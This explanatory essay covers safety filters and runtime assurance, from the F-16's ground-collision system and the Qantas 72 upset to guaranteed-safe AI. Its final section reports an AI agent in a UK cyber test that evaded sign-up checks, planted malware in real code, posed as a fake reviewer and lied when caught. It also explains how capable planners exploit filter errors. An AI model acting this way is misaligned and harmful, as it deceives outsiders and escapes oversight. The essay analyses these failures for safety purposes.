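TCAS leaves the escape manoeuvre to the pilot, but other aircraft systems move the controls themselves. Many of them follow the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha set out in 2001. A complicated controller that hasn't been fully verified normally runs the system, and a switch hands control to a simple, verified one when necessary. In a dissertation that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) describes the combined system as having the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complicated one.

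Sorting a list of numbers shows the idea. A fast, intricate program sorts the list, and a short check confirms that the output is in order and contains the same numbers. If the check fails, a slow program with a proof of correctness sorts the list again, so the final result is right however bad the fast program is. An aircraft is harder to protect because nobody can take back a bad command. The switch has to act while the simple controller can still recover the aircraft, so it needs the same kind of advance check as the drone's filter.

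*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's presentation of Sha's paper, summarises the argument for a simple core. Engineers often build several different versions of a complex component to gain reliability, but this can raise or lower reliability depending on how they combine the versions. A simple component that keeps the critical functions working is a better investment.

Aerospace engineers call this approach *runtime assurance*, because the system checks safety while it operates. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that no test programme could directly show that a neural network meets civil aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, which is about one in a billion flight hours. With runtime assurance, engineers can concentrate on verifying the monitor, the switch and the backup, and they don't have to start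 again whenever someone changes the main controller. The first ASTM standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft builds on Simplex. Hobbs and colleagues also advise against using runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job, since the extra parts cost money and can fail.

### Pulling an F-16 out of a dive

The main example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014. The pilot acts as the task policy, and the computer carries out the fallback.

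In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice told him to pull up and his instructor shouted over the radio, but he could hear neither. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

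Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, who include engineers on the project, describe the calculation. The computer repeats these steps during the flight:

- It uses the jet's GPS position and a stored terrain map to select the ground the jet might reach. The area is usually a fan that leans into any turn. In a steep dive it is an octagon, because the jet could leave the dive in any direction.
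- It divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which reduces the map to a side view of the terrain.
- It predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now. The recovery is always a roll to wings level and then a 5 g pull-up.
- If any part of that path touches the terrain profile, it commands the recovery.

The third step makes this the kind of safety filter that simulates its fallback, so it allows even a steep dive at a mountain as long as the recovery would still clear the mountain.

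Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot once the jet is clear of the terrain. Holding the manoeuvre until then also prevents chatter, which is rapid switching of control between the system and the pilot. Auto GCAS has no destination or target, and it predicts only as far ahead as a single manoeuvre. It is about as clear an example as aviation offers of a system that predicts harm without having a wider goal.

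### Why the system waits until the last moment

Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Griffin and colleagues explain that warnings had to come early enough for the pilot to react, so the systems were prone to needless alarms, which pilots learned to ignore. Some pilots also missed warnings because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious, and more training didn't help.

A warning has to sound much higher than an automatic recovery has to start, because the pilot needs time to react. For a rough estimate, suppose a jet dives at 45 degrees and 400 knots, losing about 480 feet every second. If the roll takes one second and the speed stays constant, the jet loses about 1,500 feet during the whole recovery. A warning that allowed five seconds for the pilot's reaction, as TCAS does, would have to sound at about 3,900 feet, and fighter pilots may fly well below that on purpose. An automatic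 recovery doesn't need the five seconds, so it can wait until a human could no longer avoid the crash.

How late the automatic recovery should start depended on pilots as well as physics. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers measured how many seconds remained before a recovery would just scrape the ground. They chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds and treated any automatic recovery that started with less time left as free of nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the example dive, 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 700 feet.

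Triggering late also helps safety, because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do that, leaving them with no protection. On a fighter, a barrier filter's early, gentle corrections would interfere with low flying that the pilot had fully under control.

Waiting leaves little margin for error in the map or the predicted pull-up. The system adds buffers to allow for such errors, and pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers for very low flying, which gives them less protection.

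### Preventing collisions comes third

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, explains that the system must not make the jet lose control or exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must still be able to fly low, use weapons and keep close formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

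If the requirements conflict, the higher-ranked one takes precedence and the system becomes inactive. It won't start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The designers deliberately accept that it may not prevent a crash in these conditions.

This order reverses the usual priorities of a safety filter, which puts safety ahead of the task. It makes sense for a last resort that runs on every flight, because such a system has far more opportunities to cause an accident than to prevent one. Hobbs and colleagues report that the order was critical to the system's acceptance. Pilots also trusted the system more because its recovery resembles what they learn in training.

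Flight testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Shapiro. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) reports that on the last flight, through Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada, an engineer on board saw dirt rising off the desert floor as the jet passed, and the system made no needless recoveries. If the tests were independent and typical of real dives, zero failures in 1,670 attempts would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 560. That is excellent for a last resort, but it is far from proof that the system fails only once in a billion attempts.

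Auto GCAS's record in service is the better evidence. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the manufacturer's count as 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed's Israeli division said the system had saved at least that many when she announced that Israel's F-16s would receive it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

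Any count of saves depends on judging what would have happened without the software. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the software with three saves on the F-22, while Lockheed accepts only one. In one of the disputed cases, the pilot heard the alert and recovered without the computer taking over. The F-22 also has a simpler version of the software, which uses a fixed minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a terrain map. Lockheed lacked the data for its usual analysis. These disputes affect the total but don't cast doubt on cases like the unconscious student's.

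The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019. NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, says the software's developers based it on the F-16 design. The Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers are next to receive it, according to Aviation Week.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board when its computers twice pushed the nose down, although there was no danger to avoid.

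The A330's flight computers are designed to keep the aircraft within safe limits, a feature called *flight-envelope protection*. One limit applies to the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls, and the remedy is to lower the nose. Three separate units measure the angle of attack, speed, altitude and other quantities.

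The sequence below comes from ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's account of its investigation.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:40:26 | One of the three units starts sending intermittent false values. The autopilot soon disconnects, and the crew receives many warnings, most of them spurious. |
| 04:42:27 | The computers command the nose down for less than two seconds. The aircraft reaches 8.4 degrees nose-down and descends 650 feet. |
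| 04:45:08 | The computers command a second, weaker pitch-down, and the aircraft descends about 400 feet. |
| 04:54 | After hearing about serious injuries in the cabin, the crew declares a mayday. |
| 05:32 | The aircraft lands at Learmonth in Western Australia. |

The first pitch-down threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew members were injured, 12 people seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

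The faulty unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, and it sent the result to the flight computers as valid data. To guard against false readings, the computers compared all three angles of attack and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed significantly from the other readings, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead. The method failed if a second false spike came just as the 1.2 seconds ended. The false reading then entered the calculation, even though the other two units were working normally.

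Lowering the nose would have been right if the reported angle of attack had been correct. The protection logic worked as its designers intended, but it was responding to a state the aircraft was not in.

Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests had missed the flaw. The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. It concluded that the flaw was within the accepted probability for a "hazardous" failure, the category below "catastrophic". Airbus redesigned the algorithm anyway. The accident also supports Sha's warning about relying on several versions of a component. The A330 had three units, but its safety depended on the flawed logic that combined their readings.

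### Doubtful data, fallbacks and overrides

Both systems relied on measurements that could be wrong. Auto GCAS is meant to disengage if its monitors find a fault, because the pilot is normally still flying the jet, whereas the A330's computers substituted a memorised value and kept operating. Disengaging is safer when someone else is in control, but it still requires a monitor that detects the fault. The A330's faulty unit had built-in tests for almost every potential problem, but none was designed to detect this one.

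A simple fallback wouldn't have prevented the Qantas accident, because pushing the nose down is as simple as pulling it up. Simplicity makes it easier to verify that a manoeuvre works when it is needed, but is little guide to what the manoeuvre does when it isn't. An unnecessary pull-up takes a fighter away from the ground with its pilot strapped in, whereas an unnecessary push in an airliner injures people who are out of their seats. Auto GCAS's designers had to list the situations in which even a pull-up would be dangerous, such as refuelling from another aircraft, and disable the system in them.

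An F-16 pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch Auto GCAS off. This is reasonable because the pilot also wants to avoid the ground and may have better information than the computer. Giving the same power to an AI agent would be unwise if the agent could finish its task faster with the filter off. On the A330, the first pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, so the crew could not have stopped it in time with any switch. They then had more than two and a half minutes before the second pitch-down, but Airbus issued procedures for this failure only after the accident.

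## What do the guarantees assume, and what breaks them?

A safety filter keeps a system safe under every task policy, but only if five premises hold:

- The model predicts the next state correctly, apart from a disturbance that stays within stated bounds.
- The filter has the true state, or at least a set of states that contains it.
- The failure set contains everything that must not happen.
- The system starts inside the safe set.
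- The fallback works in time, using only the force the machine really has.

On the Qantas flight, the computers had a false angle of attack, so the premise about the state failed. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that engineers often assume such premises without checking them. Their guarantee is then only that a system is safe if some controller keeps it safe, which is true but doesn't help anyone build that controller.

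### How large should the disturbance bound be?

Suppose an engineer assumes that the car's brakes always deliver at least 5 m/s², but on a wet road they deliver only 4. At 20 m/s, the filter lets the car come within 40 metres of the obstacle before it brakes fully. The car needs 50 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, even though the safety proof is correct for brakes that deliver 5 m/s².

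If the engineer allows for black ice instead, with braking of only 0.5 m/s², the car needs 400 metres to stop from 20 m/s. With 50 metres of clear road, it can go no faster than about 7 m/s, even on a dry day. In the extreme case, which Hsu and colleagues mention, the model lets the disturbance put the system into any state, so the model is never wrong but no state counts as safe.

Engineers therefore state the conditions they have allowed for, called the *operational design domain*. For a self-driving car, these may include the weather, region, time of day and kind of traffic. A guarantee then means that a particular system will not fail in a particular way under those conditions. Hsu and colleagues use this to answer the complaint that safety proofs promise absolute safety. The answer is fair, but a person or a system still has to detect when the car leaves its domain.

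*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a filter that checks its own bound on disturbances. The researchers tested it on a small drone that was learning to fly up and down near the ground. The filter estimates the disturbance from flight data and sets the bound according to how uncertain the estimate is. It overrides the learner at the edge of the safe set, and also when new measurements cast doubt on the bound. When the researchers switched on a fan, which the drone had never encountered, the drone hit the ground if the check on the bound was off, even though its safety policy allowed for the worst disturbance the engineers had assumed. With the check on, it moved away from the airstream. The method assumes that the disturbance changes gradually from place to place, so it could still fail if the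 change is abrupt.

### The freezing robot

Choosing a bound for what other people might do is even harder. In the *freezing robot problem*, a robot that allows for every possible movement of the people in a crowd soon has no path it can treat as safe, so it stops or makes pointless evasive manoeuvres.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that predicting each person's path more accurately isn't enough to solve this. Even if the robot knew everyone's exact path, a group walking towards it shoulder to shoulder would leave no gap, though the people might make room for it. In a university dining hall, one robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

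Trautman's solution predicts the people and the robot together, assuming that each makes room for the other. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) reports 488 runs in real crowds. A planner that didn't expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner, so excessive caution made the robot less safe as well as less useful. The best cooperative planner performed about as well as human operators at nearly 0.8 people per square metre.

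These were planners, but Hsu and colleagues describe the same problem in filters that assume the worst of everyone nearby. Adaptive filters reduce it by observing people and narrowing the range of behaviour they allow for. The robot can then move again because the analysis no longer covers the case where a person refuses to step aside. However, these filters usually can't guarantee safety for all time unless the engineer makes further assumptions about how people behave.

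### When the filter has the wrong state

In many robots a neural network estimates the state from camera images, and small changes to an image can cause large errors. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, present a filter from MIT that allows for deliberate tampering with the images. At each step, the filter does the following:

- It takes the image and a limit on how much an attacker could have changed each pixel, and computes proven bounds on the network's estimate.
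- It widens these bounds by the network's ordinary error, which gives a box of states that must contain the true one.
- It approves an action only if the next state would be safe from every state in the box, whatever the disturbance does. Otherwise it applies the action whose worst case is least bad.

In a simulation, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s had to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. Without a filter, an attack on the images steered it off the runway. With the GUARDIAN filter it stayed on, as did all 100,000 simulated paths consistent with the camera's observations. Each decision took about 0.03 seconds.

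For about three metres of the run, the box of possible states extended beyond the safe set. The aircraft was still safe because a hard right turn moved every possible state in a safe direction. The proof depends on one turn working for all of them, so the guarantee lapses if the aircraft might be near either edge of the runway. The proof also depends on correct limits on the attack and on the network's ordinary error, and it covers only systems that have a single control input or that engineers can split into such systems.

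Networks also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them, especially in situations unlike their training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, study filters that use a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how each action will change them. In one example, the training data never showed a simulated car entering a forbidden area. When the model predicted the result of driving in, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place, so a filter that relies on this prediction will let the car drive in.

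Their own filter, UNISafe, treats strong disagreement between several predictive networks as a failure to avoid, much as Dyna-SAuR does. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives results from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
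|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| World model alone | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures, but one attempt in five still failed. The cruder version doesn't distinguish gaps in the model from ordinary randomness. It failed slightly less often but completed fewer tasks than the arm with no filter, much like the robot that freezes in a crowd.

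### When an unlisted variable runs away

It may not be possible to write a complete failure set for an AI agent, and omissions can cause trouble even in simple machines. In *When are safety filters safe?*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) simulate a cart with a pole balanced on top. A barrier filter keeps the pole within 60 degrees of upright by controlling the force on the cart. The pole stays within its limit, but the cart drifts steadily away because the filter constrains only the pole's angle.

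A simpler example from the same paper explains how this happens. A filter keeps a variable x from falling below zero. Another variable, y, has no protection, and it changes as follows:

rate of change of y = a·y + 3x + (rate of change of x)

The filter never lets x fall faster than 2x per second, so the last two terms always add up to at least x, which is never negative. They can therefore never push y down. If a is −1, y shrinks on its own until the upward push balances it and y settles at a steady value. If a is 1, y grows on its own, and once it is positive, no command the filter permits can bring it back down. Starting from 1, it would pass 20,000 within ten seconds. Without the filter, the same controller kept y steady, because it could make x fall fast enough to push y down.

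Choi and colleagues call a barrier function *minimum phase* if some controller can make the unprotected variables settle using only the control inputs that the filter allows. In linear systems with one control input, this is possible only if those variables settle on their own. If the condition holds and the filter responds quickly enough, a suitable controller can keep the whole system within bounds. This guarantee is weaker than the safety theorem's because it doesn't cover every task policy.

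In the cart example, the controller was designed to steady the cart while the filter protected the pole. The cart still drifted when the filter's decay rate was 2, but stayed under control when the rate was 10. Another version added a motor that turns the pole directly and required the filter to steady the cart too. That worked, but the engineer first had to notice that the cart also needed steadying.

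### Bad starts and weak brakes

Kim gives a deliberately absurd example of an unsafe starting state. An object is touching a wall and moving into it at the speed of light, and its engine can change its speed by only 1 m/s every second. It hasn't crossed the wall yet, so an analysis that looks only at position counts it as safe. To fix this, the engineer must shrink the claimed safe set to states with enough stopping distance, calculated as v²/2b, as for the car, and then check that the system is inside this set before the task policy takes over.

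The fallback needs a similar check. Kim calls a barrier function a *candidate* until someone shows that, everywhere in the claimed safe set, the machine has an action within its limits that satisfies the barrier condition. Where no such action exists, the filter's optimisation problem has no solution and the theorem no longer applies. An engineer can fix this by limiting the machine's speed, or by lowering the decay rate so that the machine slows down earlier.

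Kim points out that many demonstrations can't reveal this fault because they model the robot as able to change its velocity instantly. Such a robot can always stop, so among fixed obstacles a simple rule against driving into things would protect it as well as a filter. These demonstrations are therefore poor evidence that a filter would work on anything with momentum, such as a car.

### What a learned filter can promise

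A filter that contains neural networks can still have a proved bound. For example, GUARDIAN is proved to keep the aircraft in the safe set if its assumptions hold, whatever the attacker does within the stated limit.

UNISafe has a statistical bound that limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for a strange one, but not how often it misses a danger. Seo and colleagues set the threshold for disagreement between the networks using *conformal prediction*, which uses data held back from training to choose a threshold that familiar situations will rarely exceed. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee there will be no failures. Other methods do bound the failure rate itself, but according to Hsu and colleagues, those methods assume that the system will meet the same mix of conditions in use as in training.

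Many learned systems have no guarantee. Kim calls a system *safety-informed* if its training penalises dangerous actions but doesn't rule them out, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Testing doesn't prove such a system safe. A million trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 3 in a million, and even that figure applies only to conditions like those in the trials.

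One way to regain a proof of safety is to check the network's output rather than trust it. Hsu and colleagues describe filters in which a trained network supplies the fallback, and a separate check computes every state the fallback could lead to under the permitted disturbances. If the model and the disturbance bounds are correct, a bad network only makes the filter more restrictive.

### Why a capable planner makes model errors matter more

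None of the five premises concerns the task policy's intentions, so the filter restrains a policy that is trying to crash the car just as well as a careless one. This is a major advantage over judging a system by its past behaviour, because a hostile policy could behave well until it had a reason to stop.

But the filter reliably contains a hostile policy only where its model is accurate, and a more capable planner is more likely to find where the model is wrong. Suppose a filter wrongly approves one dangerous plan in a thousand. A policy that happens to propose a single dangerous plan has a 0.1% chance of getting it approved. A planner that considers 10,000 dangerous plans will find about ten that the filter would approve, and can pick the one that best serves its task. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to safety when the planner chooses which plans the filter checks.

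If the planner learns behind the filter, it can come to prefer dangerous plans that the filter misses, because blocked plans earn it nothing while a dangerous shortcut that gets through may earn a high reward. This can happen even if the planner isn't malicious and has no information about how the filter works.

Rober and colleagues note that attacks typically cause larger perception errors than random noise or imperfect training do. In their experiments, a taxiing aircraft was safe from most starting positions under normal conditions, but ran off the runway when an attacker chose the errors.

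The same thing happened without an attacker in the block-pulling task. When Seo and colleagues used the world model alone, the fallback sometimes proposed dangerous actions because the model overestimated how safe they were. The fallback searched for the action that the model rated safest, and this led it to the model's errors.

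## Can the harms of an AI agent be written as a set of forbidden states?

A filter can forbid any harm that can be identified from the state. For the car this is easy, because the distance to the obstacle shows whether it has crashed. For an AI agent that buys things, sends emails and writes code, the state may leave out a fact that matters, or nobody may have a reliable test for whether the harm has happened. Adding memory often solves the first problem, but the second is harder.

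### A spending limit

Suppose a company lets a purchasing agent spend up to £500. If every order is £60, the first is fine but the ninth breaks the limit, so whether to allow an order depends on how much the agent has already spent. The state therefore needs to include the running total, S. The failure set is then every state in which S is more than £500.

This limit has doomed states too. Suppose the agent has spent £300 and proposes to sign a 12-month contract at £20 a month, which it can't cancel. A filter that checks only S would approve, because the first payment brings the total to just £320. But the eleventh payment will break the limit, and after signing, the agent can't prevent it. If C is the money the agent has committed but not yet paid, the safety value function is:

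V = 500 − S − C

Signing the contract would reduce V to 500 − 300 − 240 = −40, so the filter should reject it. The commitment C corresponds to the car's braking distance.

A limit of £500 in any 30 days needs more memory, because the filter has to store each day's spending so that it can drop older amounts from the total. In Bajcsy and Fisac's design for a chatbot, the state can encode the entire conversation so far. Harms that depend on the past can therefore be written as forbidden states in principle, although a larger state makes V harder to compute. The memory also has to cover everyone who can spend. If the company runs ten copies of the agent and each keeps its own total, together they can spend £5,000 without triggering any filter.

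### Consent, meaning and other people's choices

Memory helps only if the filter can record the missing fact, and it often can't record consent. Sending a patient's file to a specialist helps the patient if they agreed to it and violates their privacy if they didn't. The filter could record that the patient clicked "agree", but that record would look the same if the agent had misdescribed the request to get the click.

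Harmful messages are also hard to define as a set of forbidden states, because the same words can be harmless or harmful depending on who sends them. "I've checked this code and it looks fine" is an honest review from a colleague, but it's fraud if the code's author posts it under another name.

Other harms depend on what people do later. Advice to put all your savings into one company's shares does no harm until you follow it. Reachability analysis can treat the reader's response as a disturbance and assume the worst, but somebody could misuse almost any helpful answer. A chatbot that allowed for every possible response could say very little, just as a robot that allows for every possible movement in a crowd freezes. Bajcsy and Fisac let designers exclude some behaviour, such as a person knowingly doing something harmful. The designers then have to judge which foolish choices are plausible,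 and the guarantee doesn't cover the choices they exclude.

Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem also protects only against failures that the AI infers. They distinguish these from true failures, in which someone's critical need actually goes unmet. If a chatbot makes a racist remark and can't detect its effect on the user, the filter can satisfy the theorem even though the remark harms the user.

### Learning the failure set from examples

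People can often recognise a failure that they can't define. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used this ability to build a filter for a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Writing equations for a soft bag full of loose sweets would be extremely difficult, so they learned the filter from camera images in three steps:

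- They trained a world model, of the kind that Seo and colleagues used, which turns the images into a list of numbers, z.
- They labelled images as safe or failed, and trained a small network to give each z a score, ℓ(z), that is negative for failures.
- They used reinforcement learning to approximate the discounted safety value function, V, with ℓ as the margin and the world model's predictions in place of equations of motion.

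The fallback policy takes over if the world model predicts that an action would bring V to 0.3 or lower.

The training data came from 1,300 recorded attempts. The robot moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag without a spill in 150, and spilled sweets on the table in the other 150. The researchers labelled the failures by hand, although they believe an AI model that interprets images could do this. In their simulations, the labels came from the simulator's exact record of where everything was.

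In one of those simulations, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one example, the network trained on labels detected a failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. The value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share of trials with a fallen block from 36% to 20%.

For the real robot, the researchers deliberately trained a bad task policy on demonstrations of people lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed so that nothing fell out. With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 with it, and three of those 4 spills were of a single sweet. A well-trained policy lost one sweet in 15 attempts both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't interfere with it.

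The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and move in ways the world model's training data didn't cover. Gaps in training data can also make a filter too cautious. When the researchers trained a simulated car's world model without any right turns, the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid a collision. In Seo and colleagues' car example, by contrast, a gap led the model to predict that a dangerous move would be safe.

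Fifteen attempts is a small test, and Nakamura and colleagues say their filter has no formal assurance. It is still an advance, because the filter predicts a failure that no engineer had to write down as an equation. But the robot learned only how spills happen, after people told it what counts as a spill. That was easy to decide because anyone can see sweets on a table. Toxicity classifiers learn a failure set for text in a similar way, but people disagree much more about which remarks are toxic. To label violations of consent, people would need to know things that the recording may not contain.

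The method also needs examples of the harm because, as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge, the world model can't predict unsafe outcomes without some unsafe data. Spilling 150 bags of sweets to train a filter does little harm, but emptying 150 bank accounts for the same purpose would be unacceptable.

### Does it help to protect only needs?

Bajcsy and Fisac try to reduce the problem by separating *needs*, which the AI must never violate, from *values*, which it should promote as far as it can. Needs define the failure set, while values belong in the AI's objective. For example, a travel agent may weigh a traveller's comfort against the price, but must not leave them stranded without essential medicine.

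They list four ways for an AI to learn about needs:

- Designers and society can write explicit rules for everyone.
- The AI can draw on common sense, such as the need to avoid electrocution.
- A user can state a personal need, such as avoiding a food that causes a severe allergic reaction.
- The AI can infer a need that nobody has stated, for example from signs that a topic distresses someone.

The distinction helps because a filter can ignore the many disagreements that are only about preferences. It also fits the mathematics, in which no number of good moments can make up for one catastrophe.

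But some of the remaining needs are hard to test for. Besides injury and financial ruin, Bajcsy and Fisac include social ostracism and psychological harm, which depend on meaning as much as most values do. Needs can also conflict. If two patients both need the only ambulance, every action leaves one need unmet, so the dispatcher is already in a doomed state. The fallback's choice then depends on how the designer scored the two failures, which is again a value judgment.

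The formal model also has only one human, the user. It treats other people as part of the state of the world, so a designer who focuses on the user's needs could overlook harm to them. The distinction therefore shortens the list of harms but doesn't make the difficult ones much easier to define.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach has three parts:

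- A *world model* describes how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The car analysis is a small example. Its world model is the equation of motion, its specification is that the distance never falls below zero, and calculating V proves that the specification holds.

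"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Rules written in ordinary language and interpreted by an opaque AI are near the bottom. Hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties rank higher, and a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context is at the top. The paper ranks world models similarly, from learned simulators that nobody can inspect to models checked against the laws of physics.

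Bridge building is one proposed precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for better world models, but it is weaker evidence that harms can be specified, because nobody had to work out what counted as a collapsed bridge.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty. They explain that to prove a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would need a very detailed world model and a definition of "harm", a term with disputed borderline cases. The engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

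The paper also answers the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. One answer is that the guarantee can take the model's errors into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This works well for short tasks. But if ε is 1 in 1,000 and an agent takes 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is only about 37%. The limit on ε also has to hold for a capable planner, which may seek out the model's errors.

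Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker than it looks because a verifier has to rule out every dangerous plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. An agent can also do harm without reliable plans, by trying many things.

Dalrymple and colleagues' best answer is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but explicit assumptions can still be too weak to prove anything useful, especially about people. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and note that it would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours instead and requiring the proof to cover all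 of them. A set wide enough to be trustworthy can bring back the freezing robot problem, in which the robot stops because it can't prove any movement safe. A highly accurate model faces the objection in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a trusted system this capable might as well do the work itself.

The proposal looks most practical where engineers can restrict what the AI can affect. For open-ended harm, it is still a research programme, and so is the guardrail that Bengio, who co-wrote the proposal, is developing at LawZero.

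### Testing the idea on a real incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested several models on a hacking exercise. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse.

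In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. It did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 targeted a public software project on GitHub. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent used the anonymity network Tor to get around sign-up checks, then submitted malware inside what looked like an ordinary bug fix. It used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code. The Record reports that it also emailed the developers under false identities. When a GitHub user identified the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history and claimed that the malicious part was an accident. The project's maintainer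 refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Each of the seven rules in the table would have forbidden at least part of this. The rules replace the agent's long transcript with a few true-or-false facts, a technique called predicate abstraction.

| Forbidden if the agent has... | Could testers have listed it beforehand? | What else would it block? |
|---|---|---|
| contacted any outside computer, except to download from approved sites | Yes | Useful tools on other sites |
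| opened an account on an outside service | Yes | Signing a user up for a service at their request |
| submitted code to a project outside its task | Yes | Fixing a bug in someone else's software |
| used two accounts in the same discussion | Only if they had thought of fake reviewers | Separate accounts that test and approve code |
| submitted code with a hidden function | Yes, but without an exact test | Honest changes with poor descriptions |
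| deceived someone to win their approval | Yes, but without an exact test | Authorised tests with fake phishing emails |
| affected someone who has not agreed to take part | Yes, but without an exact test | Most unsolicited emails |

The first rule alone would have stopped the attack on the project. It lists what the agent may do and forbids everything else, so someone could write it without foreseeing fake reviewers. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, but did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now plans network controls that are more selective than a complete ban.

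The rule about two accounts is much easier to write in hindsight. AISI had never observed a model try to manipulate real people in this way, and it wasn't clear to the testers that they needed to forbid it. Even if they had listed this trick, they would have had to think of many others. Like the spending limit for ten copies of an agent, the rule would also need memory that covers every run, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

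*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) provides evidence that outside barriers can work where an agent's own judgement fails. The researchers tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. In the other runs, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as blocked email, rather than the harm. The researchers divided the attacks into five stages, and creating a fake identity was the first that affected anything outside the task. A filter that blocked new accounts could therefore have stopped many attacks before any code reached a maintainer, as long as the agent couldn't find another route.

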